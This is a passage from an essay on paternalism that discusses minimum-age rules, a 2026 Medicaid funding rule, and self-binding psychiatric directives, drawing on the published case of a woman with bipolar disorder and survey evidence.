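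Minimum ages are blunter because no amount of reflection satisfies them. They are most clearly justified for children, whom Mill excluded from his principle. But children's choices also involve parents and doctors, and a rule may override the parents and doctors too. In *Medicaid Program; Prohibition on Federal Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Funding* (2026), CMS, the agency that runs Medicaid, ended federal Medicaid funding for gender-transition treatment of patients under 18, effective October 13, 2026. *Medicaid Gender Care Rule May Face Uphill Legal Battle* (McCrear and Hall-Partyka, 2026) reports that 21 states and the District of Columbia had already sued to overturn the rule. The refusal calculation can't settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about how much the treatment helps, as well as how many patients would regret it.

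### Binding oneself in advance

The objection that other people have no right to decide is much weaker if the person asked them to. In a self-binding directive, someone with a recurring mental illness asks doctors to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released when he heard the sirens. They go further than a commitment contract at a gym, which makes one option more expensive, because the patient is asking other people to use force.

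*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first case report of a self-binding directive in use. It describes a woman, given the name Jessica, who has bipolar disorder and had been in hospital four times. In 2021, while well, she wrote that she should be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", described how she behaves when she can no longer make decisions, and predicted that she would disagree with the plan. When she became manic, she did disagree, arguing that she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was partly true, because she had been depressed during the drafting and her doctors had paused it until she recovered. They detained her under mental health law. Almost a year later, she was well again and still wanted doctors to follow the plan.

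Jessica's approval afterwards would be weak evidence by itself, like the approval of Pettigrew's reluctant adoptive father. But she had also asked for the treatment beforehand, so the treatment can't have created the values she judged it by. Her forecast was also good, because it was based on several earlier episodes. Few people choosing a career or sterilization have that kind of experience.

One case can't show how often directives turn out this well, and Jessica's was chosen partly because she was willing to publish it. Her case also shows how easily directives fail in practice, since at least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis and only two used the document.

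*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 565 explanations from a British survey of people with the disorder. Of the respondents, 82% supported self-binding, mostly because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill, and 12% opposed it. Only about 6% of the people invited completed the survey, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Some opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid too. The majority's support does not justify binding these opponents, since a directive has authority only over the person who signs it.

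The law on self-binding varies by country. The Netherlands has provided for it since 2008, according to *Choosing to limit choice* (2012). Germany had no such provision in 2023, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023). In England and Wales, Jessica's document was not legally binding, and her doctors still had to decide that detaining her was necessary and lawful.

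The strongest argument for following a directive is that the person has lost the capacity to decide. Gergel and Owen (2015) describe self-binding as a way for someone who has capacity to take control of an illness that will take that capacity away. On this view, the directive resolves a conflict between what a person wants when she can weigh her options and what she wants when she can't. That gives it more authority than the young Russian's attempt to bind his middle-aged self, whose judgment was sound.

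Directives are most useful early in an episode, before a patient has spent her savings or lost her job, but she may still have capacity then. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost it, much of the damage is done. If they act sooner, they override a competent refusal because of an earlier wish. A systematic review, *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, recommends directives that depend on an assessment of capacity and an independent review. Jessica's description of her own warning signs helps with the assessment, because doctors can compare her behavior with what she said to look for. But they would still have to decide what to do if she showed all the signs and gave a sensible reason for refusing.
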